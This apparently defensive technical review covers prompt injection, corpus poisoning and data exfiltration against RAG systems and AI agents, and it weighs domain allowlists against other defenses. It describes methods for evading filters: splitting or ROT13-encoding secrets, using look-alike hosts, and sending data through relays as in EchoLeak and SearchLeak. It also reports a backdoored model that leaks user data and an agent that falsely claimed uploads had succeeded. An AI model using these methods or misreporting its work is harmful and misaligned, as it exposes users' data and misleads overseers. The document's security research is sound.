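These checks need the original file. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) point out in *CrackedPDFs* that converting a PDF to plain text discards the positions, colors and other evidence that text was hidden. PromptGuard, a filter for planted instructions, missed many of these instructions when it received only the extracted text. A detector that also used the PDF's structure scored 0.960 on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The researchers made all the PDFs with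 their own generator and don't claim that the detector would do as well on real documents.

An operator can also have the model read an image of each page, which keeps most hidden text out of the prompt. This costs much more than text extraction, and a service may not do it consistently. In Liu and Ming's tests, none of the 25 methods worked on Gemini's web chat in documents of 1, 40 and 80 pages. At 120 pages, 21 of them worked, apparently because the service had switched to text extraction without telling the user. An operator who relies on page images should also test with long documents.

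The right method depends on how long the user can wait. A loader that copies documents overnight has time to render each page and compare it with the extracted text. A fetch tool runs while a user waits for an answer, so it may have to rely on structural checks and render only the files they flag.

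## Does limiting retrieval to trusted domains keep hostile or false text out?

A file can pass every type check and still contain a falsehood or a planted instruction. Many operators therefore use an allowlist, which restricts the loader or fetch tool to domains they have chosen in advance as reliable. This excludes most unknown sources, but the text on an allowed domain is often written by someone other than the domain's owner.

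### Who runs a site and who writes on it

One company runs Reddit, a discussion site, but anyone with an account can post there. An operator who puts Reddit on an allowlist is trusting all of those people as well as the company. Other reputable sites also publish text by outsiders:

| Site | Who can add text | Does a narrower path rule help? |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki | Often anyone, in the article itself | No, because good and bad edits share an address |
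| Code host | Each project's members, and anyone who comments | Yes, if it covers only one project's files |
| Forum | Anyone with an account | It limits the subject but not the authors |
| News site | Journalists, guest writers and commenters | Only if outsiders' text has its own section |
| Page with advertising | Advertisers | No, but the loader can remove the advertisements |

Vísir, a mainstream Icelandic news portal, publishes news and, in a separate section, opinion pieces by members of the public. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026), five social science students with a background in EU affairs checked the sources behind an AI service's answers about the European Union. They flagged Vísir pages as untrustworthy eight times, and every page they flagged was one of these opinion pieces.

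Mochizuki, Noguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, rate publishers by how hard it is to get text onto their sites. Social platforms and self-owned websites have a low barrier, edited media a medium one, and governments and universities a high one. In May 2026, they collected 3,861 answers about American and Japanese political parties from three models with web search. Low-barrier sources made up 12.9% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's citations on American parties and 17.2% on Japanese ones, but at most 0.1% of GPT-5's. Because the ratings apply to publishers, an outsider's opinion piece on the Icelandic news site Vísir would presumably count as edited media. The share of cited text written by outsiders may therefore be higher than these figures. But a cited source doesn't always shape the answer. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities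 in Generative Engines* (2025) found that models often cite low-barrier sources but reflect their content poorly.

Advertisements are easy to overlook because the site's owner may never have seen them. *AdInject* (2025) used ordinary ad delivery to put hostile text in front of agents that browse the web. About half the attacks worked even when the agent's prompt contained a defense written with knowledge of the attack. *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, tests sponsored content and community posts separately.

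### How a planted passage changes an answer

Corpus poisoning means planting text in a corpus to change a RAG system's answers. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) identifies two conditions for success. The retriever must select the planted passage (the retrieval condition), and the passage must lead the model to give the attacker's answer (the generation condition).

A planted passage must be retrieved and must also change the model's answer, and these conditions can conflict. A passage that merely repeats the question will match it closely but gives the model no reason to change its answer. Zou and colleagues therefore wrote each passage in two parts, one to attract the retriever and one with a false account. They needed no access to the retriever, the model or the other documents. For each of 100 questions per test set, they added five passages to a corpus of between 2.7 million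 and 8.8 million. PaLM 2, a Google model, gave the attacker's answer to between 91% and 99% of the questions. On one test set, the first part alone succeeded 3% of the time, the second alone 69%, and the two together 97%.

The system in these tests gave the model only five passages. The planted ones usually took all five places and repeated the same false account, so the model had little reason to doubt it. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later reported even better results for the attacker with a single planted passage per question.

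Both attacks require the attacker to get text into the corpus. An allowlist makes this harder, but the attacker may still be able to do so through some permitted sites.

### Planted text on popular sites

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that run many searches and write a report from the results. They asked the agents 176 questions on subjects such as restaurants, antivirus software and investments. Sites with user-written content supplied 17% to 23% of the pages that three open-source agents retrieved, and the same few pages appeared for different questions. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions. An attacker who alters such a page doesn't need to predict the user's exact question.

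To avoid posting false text on the real web, Zhang and colleagues intercepted the search results and added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business to the snippet of one popular page. That page appeared in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the agent. When it appeared, the report named the invented product or business 38% to 51% of the time, so the attack succeeded in 22% to 37% of all runs.

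How often the planted text worked depended heavily on its subject. After seeing the planted text, the agents named an invented roadside assistance company in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in no more than 30%. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so current models may be harder to fool.

Companies already plant text for AI systems to find. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that peptide sellers spammed a Reddit forum for biohackers for this purpose. Reddit has started using its own AI against such marketing, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes groups that plant text as sabotage and once got DuckDuckGo's AI summary to report that Donald Trump had died of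 rabies.

Better models resist planted instructions more reliably than they resist falsehoods. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) added one unreliable page to real search results in 300 test cases and tried 17 models. GPT-4.1-mini gave the harmful answer in 90.5% of trials when given the results of a single search. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could run further searches, did so in 4.6%. GPT-5, which could also run further searches, never followed planted instructions but was still vulnerable to other kinds of bad content. Across all the systems, misinformation was the most successful of the five kinds tested. Dong and colleagues kept only test cases that had already fooled a small model, so the percentages help compare systems but do not predict how often real searches go wrong.

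### Sites that change after approval

A site can change after an operator approves it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed how an attacker could exploit such changes in image datasets that contain only captions and web addresses, from which each user downloads the images. If a site's domain registration lapses, anyone can buy the domain and serve different images from the same addresses.

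An attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images, for $60. That is about 40,000 images, which is more than an attack needs. In a private test, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 of the images, and the resulting model misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. They looked for signs that anyone had attacked these datasets in this way and found none.

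An allowlist entry remains valid when the domain changes hands, so a loader that revisits approved addresses can retrieve text from an owner nobody has vetted. The danger may be greater in a small corpus, where a single page can be the only source for an answer. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) describes a similar problem at Maven Central, a repository of Java software. Whoever controls a domain can publish packages under the matching name, so the buyer of a lapsed domain could release malicious updates to packages that developers already trust. Operators should delete allowlist entries they no longer need, check the registrations of the rest, and suspend any domain with a new owner until someone has reviewed the site again.

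Carlini and colleagues' other attack requires control of a page for only a few minutes. Wikipedia releases copies of the whole encyclopedia on a fixed schedule. If an attacker edits an article just before the copying program reaches it, the false text stays in the copy even if an editor soon removes it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict the time of copying to within about 30 minutes. They estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English articles in a copy, without accounting for Wikipedia's limits on editing and its bans on abusive users. A loader that visits its sources at the same time every night is just as predictable, so it should vary the time.

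### What the allowlist changes

With an allowlist, an attacker can't just register a new domain for a few dollars and wait for the system to find it. They have to post on a permitted site, buy a lapsed domain that is still on the list, break into a permitted site or recruit an insider. The list also excludes much material that no attacker planted. Dong and colleagues found that 4.3% of top search results came from content farms, which mass-produce shallow articles, or similar sites.

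How much harder an allowlist makes an attack depends on the most open site on the list. A list of ten government sites and Reddit gives an attacker almost the same opportunity as Reddit alone.

An allowlist does not check whether a statement is true, so a government page with an error gets through. It also has no effect on email, uploads and shared files, which reach the corpus without a web fetch. The attack in *EchoLeak*, for example, arrived by email. An operator needs separate rules for these sources, such as excluding messages from outside senders.

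### Measures that support the list

Path rules work best on sites that put different authors' text under different URL paths. On a code host, an operator can permit one project's files and leave out its discussion pages, so only people with permission to change the project can write the text the model receives. A rule could also exclude Vísir's opinion section. The loader can apply these rules even if the operator's proxy can't read paths.

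A loader can also store a snapshot of each approved page and a cryptographic hash of its text. If the hash differs when the loader fetches the page again, the text has changed, and the loader can keep using the old copy until someone reviews the new one. This protects against lapsed domains, and six of the image datasets adopted hashes after Carlini and colleagues warned their maintainers.

Hashes can't distinguish an attack from a harmless edit. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Many web pages change even more often because they include dates or advertisements. Hashing the extracted article is therefore better than hashing the whole page. A hash also doesn't protect against planted text that was already there when the operator approved the page.

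Reviewing text before indexing it can catch hostile or false content. Reviewers should read what the loader extracted, since hidden text does not appear on the page. For Wikipedia, waiting before indexing also helps, because volunteers do much of the reviewing. Carlini and colleagues estimated that editors would reverse 50% of malicious edits during a five-minute wait and 90% during a one-day wait. Waiting would help less for articles that few people watch.

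Automatic detectors are a poor substitute for reviewers. Zhang and colleagues tested three detectors that look for unnatural wording, but the planted snippets read more smoothly than real posts, so filtering out awkward text would have removed real posts instead of the planted snippets.

Finally, the operator should record each passage's address, author if known, fetch time, hash and reviewer in the corpus. If a source turns out to be compromised, the operator can then delete everything from it and find the answers that relied on it. Checking the answers alone would miss many problems. In Einarsson and colleagues' study, web answers with a flagged source were about as fluent and relevant as the others.

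### What a narrow list costs

Einarsson and colleagues also measured how much having few sources limits a system's ability to answer questions. Their service answered 287 questions about the European Union twice, once from about 670 vetted articles and once from the open web. Of the answers they assessed, reviewers found that 91.5% of those from the web addressed the question, compared with 48.5% of those from the vetted articles. When the articles did not cover a question, the model usually responded that they did not.

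Among the answers that addressed the question, reviewers considered 87% of those from vetted articles publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% of those from the web, although the two groups did not cover the same questions. Across all reviewed answers, they flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers and 6% of the vetted-article answers. These two rates are not directly comparable, because reviewers could flag a vetted article only for being outdated and a web page only for being untrustworthy or irrelevant.

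Excluding a few sites has a much smaller downside. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight sites with user-written content, one agent retrieved an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5. An automatic quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers warn that this score mainly measures how well the model writes, so it may not reflect the loss of practical advice from ordinary users. The agent could still search the rest of the web, which an allowlist would prevent.

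Stored copies also go out of date. The vetted articles in the Icelandic study dated from 2011 to 2013, so they could not cover the 2026 referendum on reopening membership talks. Old documents can also make a model abandon a correct answer. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) found that this happened at rates of 17% to 91% in law, software and policy, depending on the model and subject. In a test with 87 medical questions, up-to-date documents did not turn any correct answer into a wrong one. Each stored copy therefore needs an expiry date that suits its subject. A product manual may be good for a year, while a price list may need checking every week.

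## How well do allowlists work in experiments?

Two research groups have compared a domain allowlist with other defenses against data theft. In both comparisons, the allowlist stopped every attempt to send a secret to the attacker's host, while several of the alternatives failed. The allowlist's perfect scores are less informative than the other defenses' failures, because both groups kept the attacker's host off the list.

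### An agent that leaks while it summarizes

Lan and colleagues built an agent on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model from 2024. In every run, the user asked for a summary of a web page. The prompt also included private data such as an API key, and the page contained instructions to send that data to the attacker's server.

The researchers put the instructions in the page's title, description, body or link text. The agent reached the page either directly or through redirects, and the instructions asked for the secret either whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 resulting configurations 30 times.

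The attacker's server received at least one request in 423 of 480 runs (88%). This included 238 of the 240 runs in which the planted instructions asked for the whole secret and 185 of the 240 in which they asked for pieces. In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer shown to the user was harmless. The agent never contacted the attacker's server in 120 runs with ordinary pages, so the planted instructions almost certainly caused the requests.

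Splitting the secret makes each request look more innocent, but the model has to keep track of the pieces over several calls. The paper measures this trade-off with Leak@k, the share of runs in which sensitive data appears in at least one of the first k requests. Any run that counts for Leak@1 must also count for Leak@3, so the reported values of 26.3% for Leak@1 and 15.8% for Leak@3 can't both be right under this definition. The paper also doesn't report how often all four pieces arrived, so readers can't tell how often the attacker could have rebuilt the secret.

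### Eight defenses against one attack

Lan and colleagues then tested defenses on one configuration, with the instructions in the page body and the secret sent whole. Each row of the table covers 30 runs.

| Defense | Runs with an attempted request | Runs in which a request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Stronger system prompt | 20 | 20 |
| Delimiters around the page text | 30 | 30 |
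| Stronger prompt and delimiters | 17 | 17 |
| Domain allowlist | 30 | 0 |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 25 | 0 |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 7 | 0 |
| Filter for random-looking values | 0 | 0 |
| All of the above | 0 | 0 |

The stronger system prompt told the model to treat web content as data and never obey it, which reduced leaks from 100% to 67%. Delimiters (markers around the page text, here with a warning that everything inside was untrusted) made no difference on their own. The model leaked in 20 runs with the stronger prompt alone and 17 with delimiters added, a difference too small to show that they helped.

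With the allowlist, the model was still fooled into attempting the request every time, but the software blocked each attempt, so the attacker gained nothing.

### How much a perfect score proves

Thirty runs is a small sample. When a defense has no failures in n trials, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the uncertainty in a percentage, is z²/(n + z²), where z is 1.96. For 30 trials, this is 3.84/33.84, or about 11%. A defense that let through one attack in 20 would still stop all 30 attacks in about a fifth of such tests.

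This calculation suits a defense whose success varies from run to run, such as a warning to the model. An allowlist gives the same answer each time it checks the same address, so the 30 runs mostly repeated one test of whether the software refuses a host that is not on the list. Lan and colleagues chose a domain that nobody could mistake for one of the four permitted hosts. They did not test the allowlist with look-alike names, redirects or a permitted site that passes data on, though they mention compromised sites and open redirects as ways around it. Their result confirms that the check worked, but gives little evidence about how often real lists have gaps.

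The results for the other filters are harder to accept. These filters act only after the model has written its request, so they should not affect the number of attempts, yet it fell from 30 to 25, 7 and 0. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking values when the filter for them was active, but they don't describe how information about the filter could have reached the model. They also suggest that the model sometimes encoded the secret, which would explain why the word filter caught so little. Encoded secrets should then have passed that filter and reached the attacker, but none did.

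The filter for suspicious addresses blocked numeric addresses, certain domain endings and telltale words in the path. The attacker's domain ended in `.net`, which was not one of those endings, so the filter probably blocked it because of a word in the path, which an attacker could easily change.

### The same leak in different words

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave an agent a secret token and a rule that it could send the token to only one trusted host. The agent read a page and took one action, using tools that only recorded what it tried to send. An attack counted as successful only if the agent leaked the token after reading the hostile page but not after reading a clean one.

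OpenAI's gpt-4o leaked nothing in 200 trials of ten plainly worded attacks. Rahman and Kim then reworded one of these attacks without changing its goal. Some versions presented the token as a routine technical field in the request, and others gave the attacker's host a name resembling the trusted one. gpt-4o leaked the token in 64 of the 160 trials in this set, or 40%. The set included 20 trials of the original wording, in which gpt-4o leaked nothing.

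The exact leak rate is unstable. A repeat of the experiment gave 51 leaks instead of 64, and five versions of one successful trick had success rates ranging from 0% to 100%. An attacker who tried three of those versions would have had about a 96% chance that at least one worked. Inventing a new trick was much harder, as 13 attempts produced no leaks in 130 trials.

When Rahman and Kim removed the rule about the trusted host, the leak rate under the reworded attacks rose only from 32% to 38%, so the rule had apparently prevented few leaks. The model seems to have processed the reworded instruction as part of its task and therefore never treated the request as a disclosure. A good score against a fixed set of obvious attacks can thus give an operator false confidence.

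### Old models and newer ones

Both groups relied on models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones often resist planted instructions better. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, tested such instructions in tasks that produce industrial documents. The attacks succeeded in 89.7% of trials on Qwen2.5 7B, 55.8% on gpt-4o and 10.7% on a newer Claude Sonnet. The models had no tools, so these figures measure corrupted documents rather than stolen data. Attacks meant to insert false information still succeeded in 45% of trials on Claude Sonnet.

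Newer models differ widely in their vulnerability to indirect prompt injection. In the *INFUSE* benchmark (2026), attacks compromised 41.9% of runs with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview but only 8.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Lan and colleagues argue that more capable models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) found some support for this within the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families, where larger models followed planted instructions more often. The largest Qwen3 model tested had 32 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for the leading commercial models.

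A finished product may also leak less often than its underlying model. Rahman and Kim tried several of their successful wordings on ChatGPT and saw no leaks in 48 trials, so the 95% interval for the leak rate extends up to 7.4%. They could not tell which part of the product was responsible, and they checked only whether the token appeared in the reply.

Better models reduce the number of attempts, but an allowlist should refuse an unlisted host just as reliably with an old model.

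### Defenses that judge the incoming text

SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that its developers trained to ignore instructions in a separate channel for untrusted text. Rahman and Kim compared it with other defenses on the same base model, using reworded attacks.

| Defense | Attacks that leaked the token |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Separate channel for page text | 38.8% |
| SecAlign | 32.5% |
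| Domain allowlist | 0% |
| Planner/reader split | 0% |

The first three figures show that SecAlign left the problem unsolved, but each comes from one batch of trials, which is not enough evidence that it made the model worse. A faulty installation is unlikely to explain the failure, because SecAlign blocked a standard injection in all 20 trials, while the ordinary model followed it every time. SecAlign's training seems not to have carried over to an agent with tools.

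A broader rule in the prompt worked better on gpt-4o. When the rule listed several ways of leaking the token and forbade sending it "in any form", the reworded attacks failed in all 120 trials. Without that phrase, the model leaked the token in 39 of 80 trials. An operator can add such a rule with little effort but should not depend on it, because a small change in wording made so much difference.

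Rahman and Kim also used a second model to check each page for instructions to disclose a secret. It flagged all 80 hostile pages and no clean ones. Its prompt described the behavior to look for, so this result is a best case.

In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) obtained much worse results with two existing filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard. In their scenario, an attacker publishes an open model with a backdoor, which is hidden behavior added during training. When a question contains certain ordinary words, the model reads the user's stored details and sends them to the attacker in what looks like a search request. This worked in more than 94% of triggered queries in every configuration. The attacker's server then returns passages that steer the conversation toward more personal details.

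The filters checked these returned passages. Passages that openly requested the details got past both the retrieval ranking and the filter in 40% of cases with NeMo Guardrails and 27% with LLM Guard. For passages that only hinted at the details within factual text, the figures were 87% and 81%. Most of the disguised passages that failed were ranked too low to reach either filter.

Even a perfect filter on retrieved text would not have stopped the first theft. The backdoor was in the model, so the data left before any hostile passage arrived, and neither filter inspected outgoing requests. Zhang and Pei recommend an allowlist for search and web tools but did not test one. It should block the theft if the attacker's server is not on the list, because the check works the same way whether a web page or the model's backdoor caused the request. It would not block the theft if the operator had approved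 that server as a source of documents.

### Filters that look for the secret on its way out

A filter on outgoing requests can search for the secret itself. Rahman and Kim's first version searched for the exact secret token and refused to send it to any host except the trusted one. They then asked gpt-4o to send the token in six forms, one plain and five disguised, such as reversed. The filter reduced the share of trials that leaked only from 56.7% to 50%, because it caught just the plain form.

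Their second version of the filter undid the five disguises before searching, and leaks fell to zero, but they had written it for exactly those disguises. They next tried three encodings that it could not undo, including ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. ROT13 leaked in every trial. The other two never leaked, with or without the filter, so the overall leak rate for the three encodings was 33.3%.

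An attacker can also get past a check on single requests by splitting the secret across several. For example, Lan and colleagues' filter for random-looking values blocked those longer than 10 characters with a Shannon entropy (a measure of how varied the characters are) above 4 bits per character. The entropy of a string of n characters is at most log₂ n bits per character, so a value needs at least 17 characters to exceed 4 bits. A four-character piece cannot exceed 2 bits and is also below the length limit, so it would pass. A contract price would pass this filter even without being split.

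To catch data sent in pieces, a filter would have to combine requests over time and guess which ones belong together. It would also have to account for every encoding the model can produce. In Rahman and Kim's tests, gpt-4o reliably produced five of the six encodings they tried.

### Why checking the destination is easier

A destination check uses only the host. If the host is not on the list, the software refuses the request, even if its contents are harmless. Rewording a secret, encoding it or splitting it across several requests does not change the decision.

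This is also why the allowlist's 0% leak rate in *The Framing Gap* follows from the definition of a leak rather than from measurement. The comparison counted a leak when someone could recover the token from a request to an untrusted host, and the allowlist refuses all requests to untrusted hosts. Rahman and Kim acknowledge this and describe the result as holding "by construction".

The argument depends on the software parsing the host name correctly. Two of the reworded attacks used host names that resembled the trusted one, and gpt-4o sent the token to them in 40% and 70% of trials. A check that only tests whether a host name starts with the trusted one could accept such names. The definition also doesn't cover the agent's reply, which can still leak the secret through an image address.

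### When the secret goes to an approved service

An allowlist gives no protection if planted instructions get the agent to add the secret to a request it is supposed to make. Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested this in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* with a coding agent that had to upload a report to an approved service in some tasks. Their larger experiment had 18 attack tasks and 12 harmless ones, each run twice under every setup.

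With no network access, the agent did no harm in 36 attack runs but completed only 12 of the 24 harmless runs, because every upload failed. The researchers then let software outside the sandbox send requests to the approved service. All 24 harmless runs succeeded, but in four attack runs a secret went out with the report.

Next, they blocked requests containing any complete line from the agent's file of secrets. Two leaks remained, both from the same task, because the agent sent the secret value without the label that preceded it in the file. In a separate test, an encoded secret also got through. All these experiments used one open model and tasks written by the researchers, so how the defenses failed matters more than how often they did.

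A stricter rule permitted only a fixed set of public messages. In a small test, it blocked both attacks but also refused both harmless uploads, because the agent had written a line break in an unexpected way. Once the rule accepted the common ways of writing a line break, it let both uploads through and still blocked the attacks. Such a rule suits a status report with a fixed format, but not a search query, which can contain almost anything.

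After each of the four refusals under the stricter rule, the agent claimed that it had published the report. An operator should therefore check the logs of the software that sends the requests rather than rely on the agent's account.

### Keeping the secret away from the page

The planner/reader split instead uses capability isolation, which divides access among components so that none has everything needed to steal data. The planner model chooses the tool calls but never sees the web page. The reader model summarizes the page but has no tools and, in Rahman and Kim's version, no access to the secret. Instructions planted in the page can still distort the summary, but they can't make the reader send the secret to an attacker.

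Rahman and Kim report no leaks in 100 trials with plainly worded attacks, though they later mention one mistake by the planner. None of the 80 reworded or 30 encoded attacks succeeded. The agent produced an acceptable summary in nine of ten runs on pages without attacks. Summarizing is an easy case for this design because the planner can choose every step without seeing the page's contents.

RAG is often harder, since the reader may need both a private document and an outside page. For example, an employee might ask how a supplier's public terms differ from those in a confidential contract. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyzes a similar case, in which the reader can access private notes while drafting a reply to an email. Instructions in the email cause the reader to quote the notes, and the planner's program sends the reply as intended. Separating the planner from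 the reader prevents the email from adding a tool call, but the email can still corrupt the text that a legitimate call sends.

CaMeL, a 2025 design, addresses this by recording where each value came from. Whenever the planner's program calls a tool, ordinary code checks these records against a policy (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Xu, Liu and Nakayama tested CaMeL on 15 open models, most of them small, and only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded. But the agents completed 24.9% of harmless tasks, compared with 59.4% without a defense, partly because the models often wrote programs that would not run. One model did so in 68% of cases.

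CapLite, the paper's own system, includes something close to an allowlist for a single question. It lets the agent open a web address only if the user's request states it. When planted instructions told agents to fetch an attacker's page, undefended agents did so in 85 of 168 runs, and agents using CapLite never did. CapLite completed 28.1% of harmless tasks, so it is not much more useful than CaMeL on these models. The rule works for "summarize this page", but not for a question that requires the agent to find sources.

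### Following the data by its origin

Taint tracking labels data and everything derived from it. Lan and colleagues propose labeling web text as untrusted and blocking any network request that the text has influenced. Rahman and Kim suggest labeling the secret instead and refusing to send anything derived from it. Under either scheme, a four-character piece of a password would keep its label even though it looks harmless. Neither group built such a system.

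The difficulty is deciding what counts as derived. A language model computes each word from the entire prompt, so a cautious tracker would label everything the model writes after reading one web page as derived from that page. Cai and Wen argue in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) that a tracker must follow rewording, influence on decisions and information that persists in memory between sessions. Their tool does this offline, so it is more useful for investigating a leak than for preventing one. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that existing methods can also slow agents down considerably.

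*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlowSeal, which shows that tracking can work in a narrower setting. It labels sensitive records by owner and, outside the agent's model, checks every attempt to write or share data. Against one attack, it reduced leaks from 52.2% to 0.5%. Agents with FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. The attackers in these tests made misleading requests in conversation, and the tests excluded prompt injection. FlowSeal also relies on a separate model call to judge whether a text reveals a protected record, so it is not fully deterministic.

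An allowlist blocks data going to an unlisted host just as well, without any of this tracking. Tracking is worth adding mainly when the agent has to contact hosts that nobody can list in advance, or when an approved host is allowed to receive only some of the data.

### What an allowlist costs in finished work

Neither Lan and colleagues nor Rahman and Kim measured how much ordinary work their allowlist would prevent. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from coding. They gave 12 recent agents 89 tasks, first without restrictions and then behind a proxy that permitted 205 domains. The restricted agents also had limited access to files and no administrator rights.

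Every agent's task completion rate fell under the restrictions, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points. Costs rose by 16% to 167%, partly because agents kept trying blocked routes or built tools from source code when they could not install them normally. The experiment changed several restrictions at once, so the allowlist's share of these effects is unknown.

The researchers also found that the allowlist alone made only one task impossible. The official solutions to 36 tasks needed the network, and only nine of the 30 domains they used were on the list, but for the other tasks an equivalent file was available from a permitted site. The agents did not always find it. About a quarter of the restricted runs with complete records hit a network block, and those runs averaged 10.5 refusals each. An operator can reduce the number of blocked requests by telling the agent which hosts it may use and where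 to find substitutes for common blocked ones.

These results probably understate how much a short allowlist would impair a RAG system. The 205 domains included GitHub, the main software package indexes and every host under `amazonaws.com`. Software packages also have many mirrors, whereas a supplier's delivery terms may appear on only one site.

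## How has data leaked through permitted domains?

Allowlists often include hosts that can do more than the operator intended. Since 2025, security researchers have used permitted hosts to take data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, Salesforce Agentforce and two of Anthropic's Claude products. In ChatGPT, they got a permitted host to return the script that carried out the theft. In tests that compared allowlists with other defenses, by contrast, researchers kept the attacker's host off the list, so the software could refuse every request to it.

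| Case | Made public | Permitted host | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | June 2025 | Microsoft Teams | A permitted host does not pass requests on |
| SearchLeak | June 2026 | Bing | A permitted host does not pass requests on |
| ForcedLeak | September 2025 | An expired domain related to Salesforce | A listed domain keeps the same owner |
| Claude file uploads | October 2025 and January 2026 | Anthropic's API | Data sent to a trusted service stays in the user's account |
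| ChatGPT shared links | October 2026 | YouTube | A permitted host returns only scripts that its owner wrote |

### EchoLeak and the Teams preview service

A relay is a service on a permitted domain that fetches from or forwards to an address that someone else chooses. Link previews and page translators are relays because they have to open whatever page the user names.

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a relay in Microsoft Teams could carry data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers from a company's email and files. The flaw became CVE-2025-32711. An attacker only had to send an employee an email. A later case study by Pavan Reddy and Aditya Sanjay Gujral, *EchoLeak*, reconstructs the attack from public sources:

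1. The email contained instructions for Copilot, worded like an ordinary request to the employee. Microsoft's filter for planted instructions did not flag them.
2. The employee later asked Copilot about internal matters, and the retriever selected the email along with company documents.
3. Copilot followed the instructions and put confidential details into an image address. Microsoft's software removed outside links from answers, but it missed one of the standard ways of writing them.
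4. The employee's browser tried to load the image. Copilot's Content Security Policy (CSP) blocked images from unlisted hosts, so the image address pointed to the Teams preview service and included the attacker's address as a parameter.
5. The Teams service requested the attacker's address, and the attacker could read the confidential details in the server's log.

The browser enforced the policy correctly. It would also have checked a redirect, because the browser itself makes the second request. A relay, however, makes that request from its own server, where the policy has no effect.

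EchoLeak scored 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. Aim Security reported it privately, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May 2025, before the details appeared on June 11. Microsoft said customers did not have to do anything and that it had no evidence of real attacks.

According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes included removing embedded images and the type of link that had been missed from incoming outside content. Companies also reportedly gained an option to keep outside messages from Copilot in some contexts. These changes make it harder to plant instructions, but an attacker who finds another way to get an image into an answer could still use the relay.

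In the case study, Reddy and Gujral rate eight defenses against each step of the attack. They predict that a strict CSP would stop the automatic leak, but that labeling outside text or scanning outgoing data for secrets would not. They ran no experiments, so these ratings are their judgment. Copilot already had a CSP, but it permitted certain Microsoft services that could fetch from outside addresses.

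### SearchLeak and Bing's image search

A year later, the security company Varonis found another relay, this time in Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a company's email, meetings and files. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack in which an employee clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft address that contains a search query. Copilot treats the query's text as instructions, searches the employee's mailbox and puts the subject line of an email into an image address.

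As a further safeguard, Microsoft's software converted any markup in Copilot's answer to plain text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer piece by piece as it arrived, so by then it had already requested the image.

The page's CSP permitted every host under `bing.com`. Bing's image search takes a picture's address and fetches the picture to analyze it. The browser contacted Bing, as the policy allowed, and Bing's server then contacted the attacker's. Even a leaked subject line can expose a login code that is still valid for a few minutes. The same method could also expose meeting notes and any indexed files the employee was allowed to open.

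Microsoft assigned CVE-2026-42824 to SearchLeak on June 4, 2026, and rated it critical, though its CVSS score was 6.5, or medium. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* attributes the lower score to SearchLeak's need for a click, which EchoLeak did not require. This difference matters little when reviewing an allowlist, because the relay was equally open in both cases. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported no evidence of malicious use.

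Microsoft's 2023 fix for Bing Chat allowed images from four named Bing hosts. The wildcard in Enterprise Search was much broader and covered services unrelated to displaying an answer.

### How to close a relay

The most reliable fix is to remove the relay's host from the allowlist. If the application needs images from that host, the developers can copy them to one that only serves stored files. Replacing a wildcard with exact hostnames also works if the relay and the images are on different hosts.

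If the picture folder and the relay share a host, a path rule can permit the folder and exclude the relay. A browser can enforce this rule, but it ignores paths after a redirect, so the rule fails if any permitted address redirects the browser to the relay. On the operator's own network, only a proxy that decrypts traffic can read the path.

A company that owns the relay can also restrict it. Reddy and Gujral suggest a media proxy that requires a signature and an expiry time in each address. The application signs the addresses of images it is meant to show, and the proxy fetches only addresses with a valid signature. The model cannot produce a signature because it does not have the key. Signing gives no protection if the application automatically signs every image address in the model's answer, so it should sign only the addresses of images from sources the developers have approved.

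Relays are just as dangerous on a fetch tool's allowlist, where they also let hostile text in. If the list includes a page translator, the tool can read any public page through it, and a request to the translator can carry private data to any host.

Varonis advises companies to check their content security policies for domains that fetch URLs supplied by users. An operator can start with the documentation for the service at each domain, then test any feature that accepts a URL by entering the address of a server they control and checking whether a request arrives.

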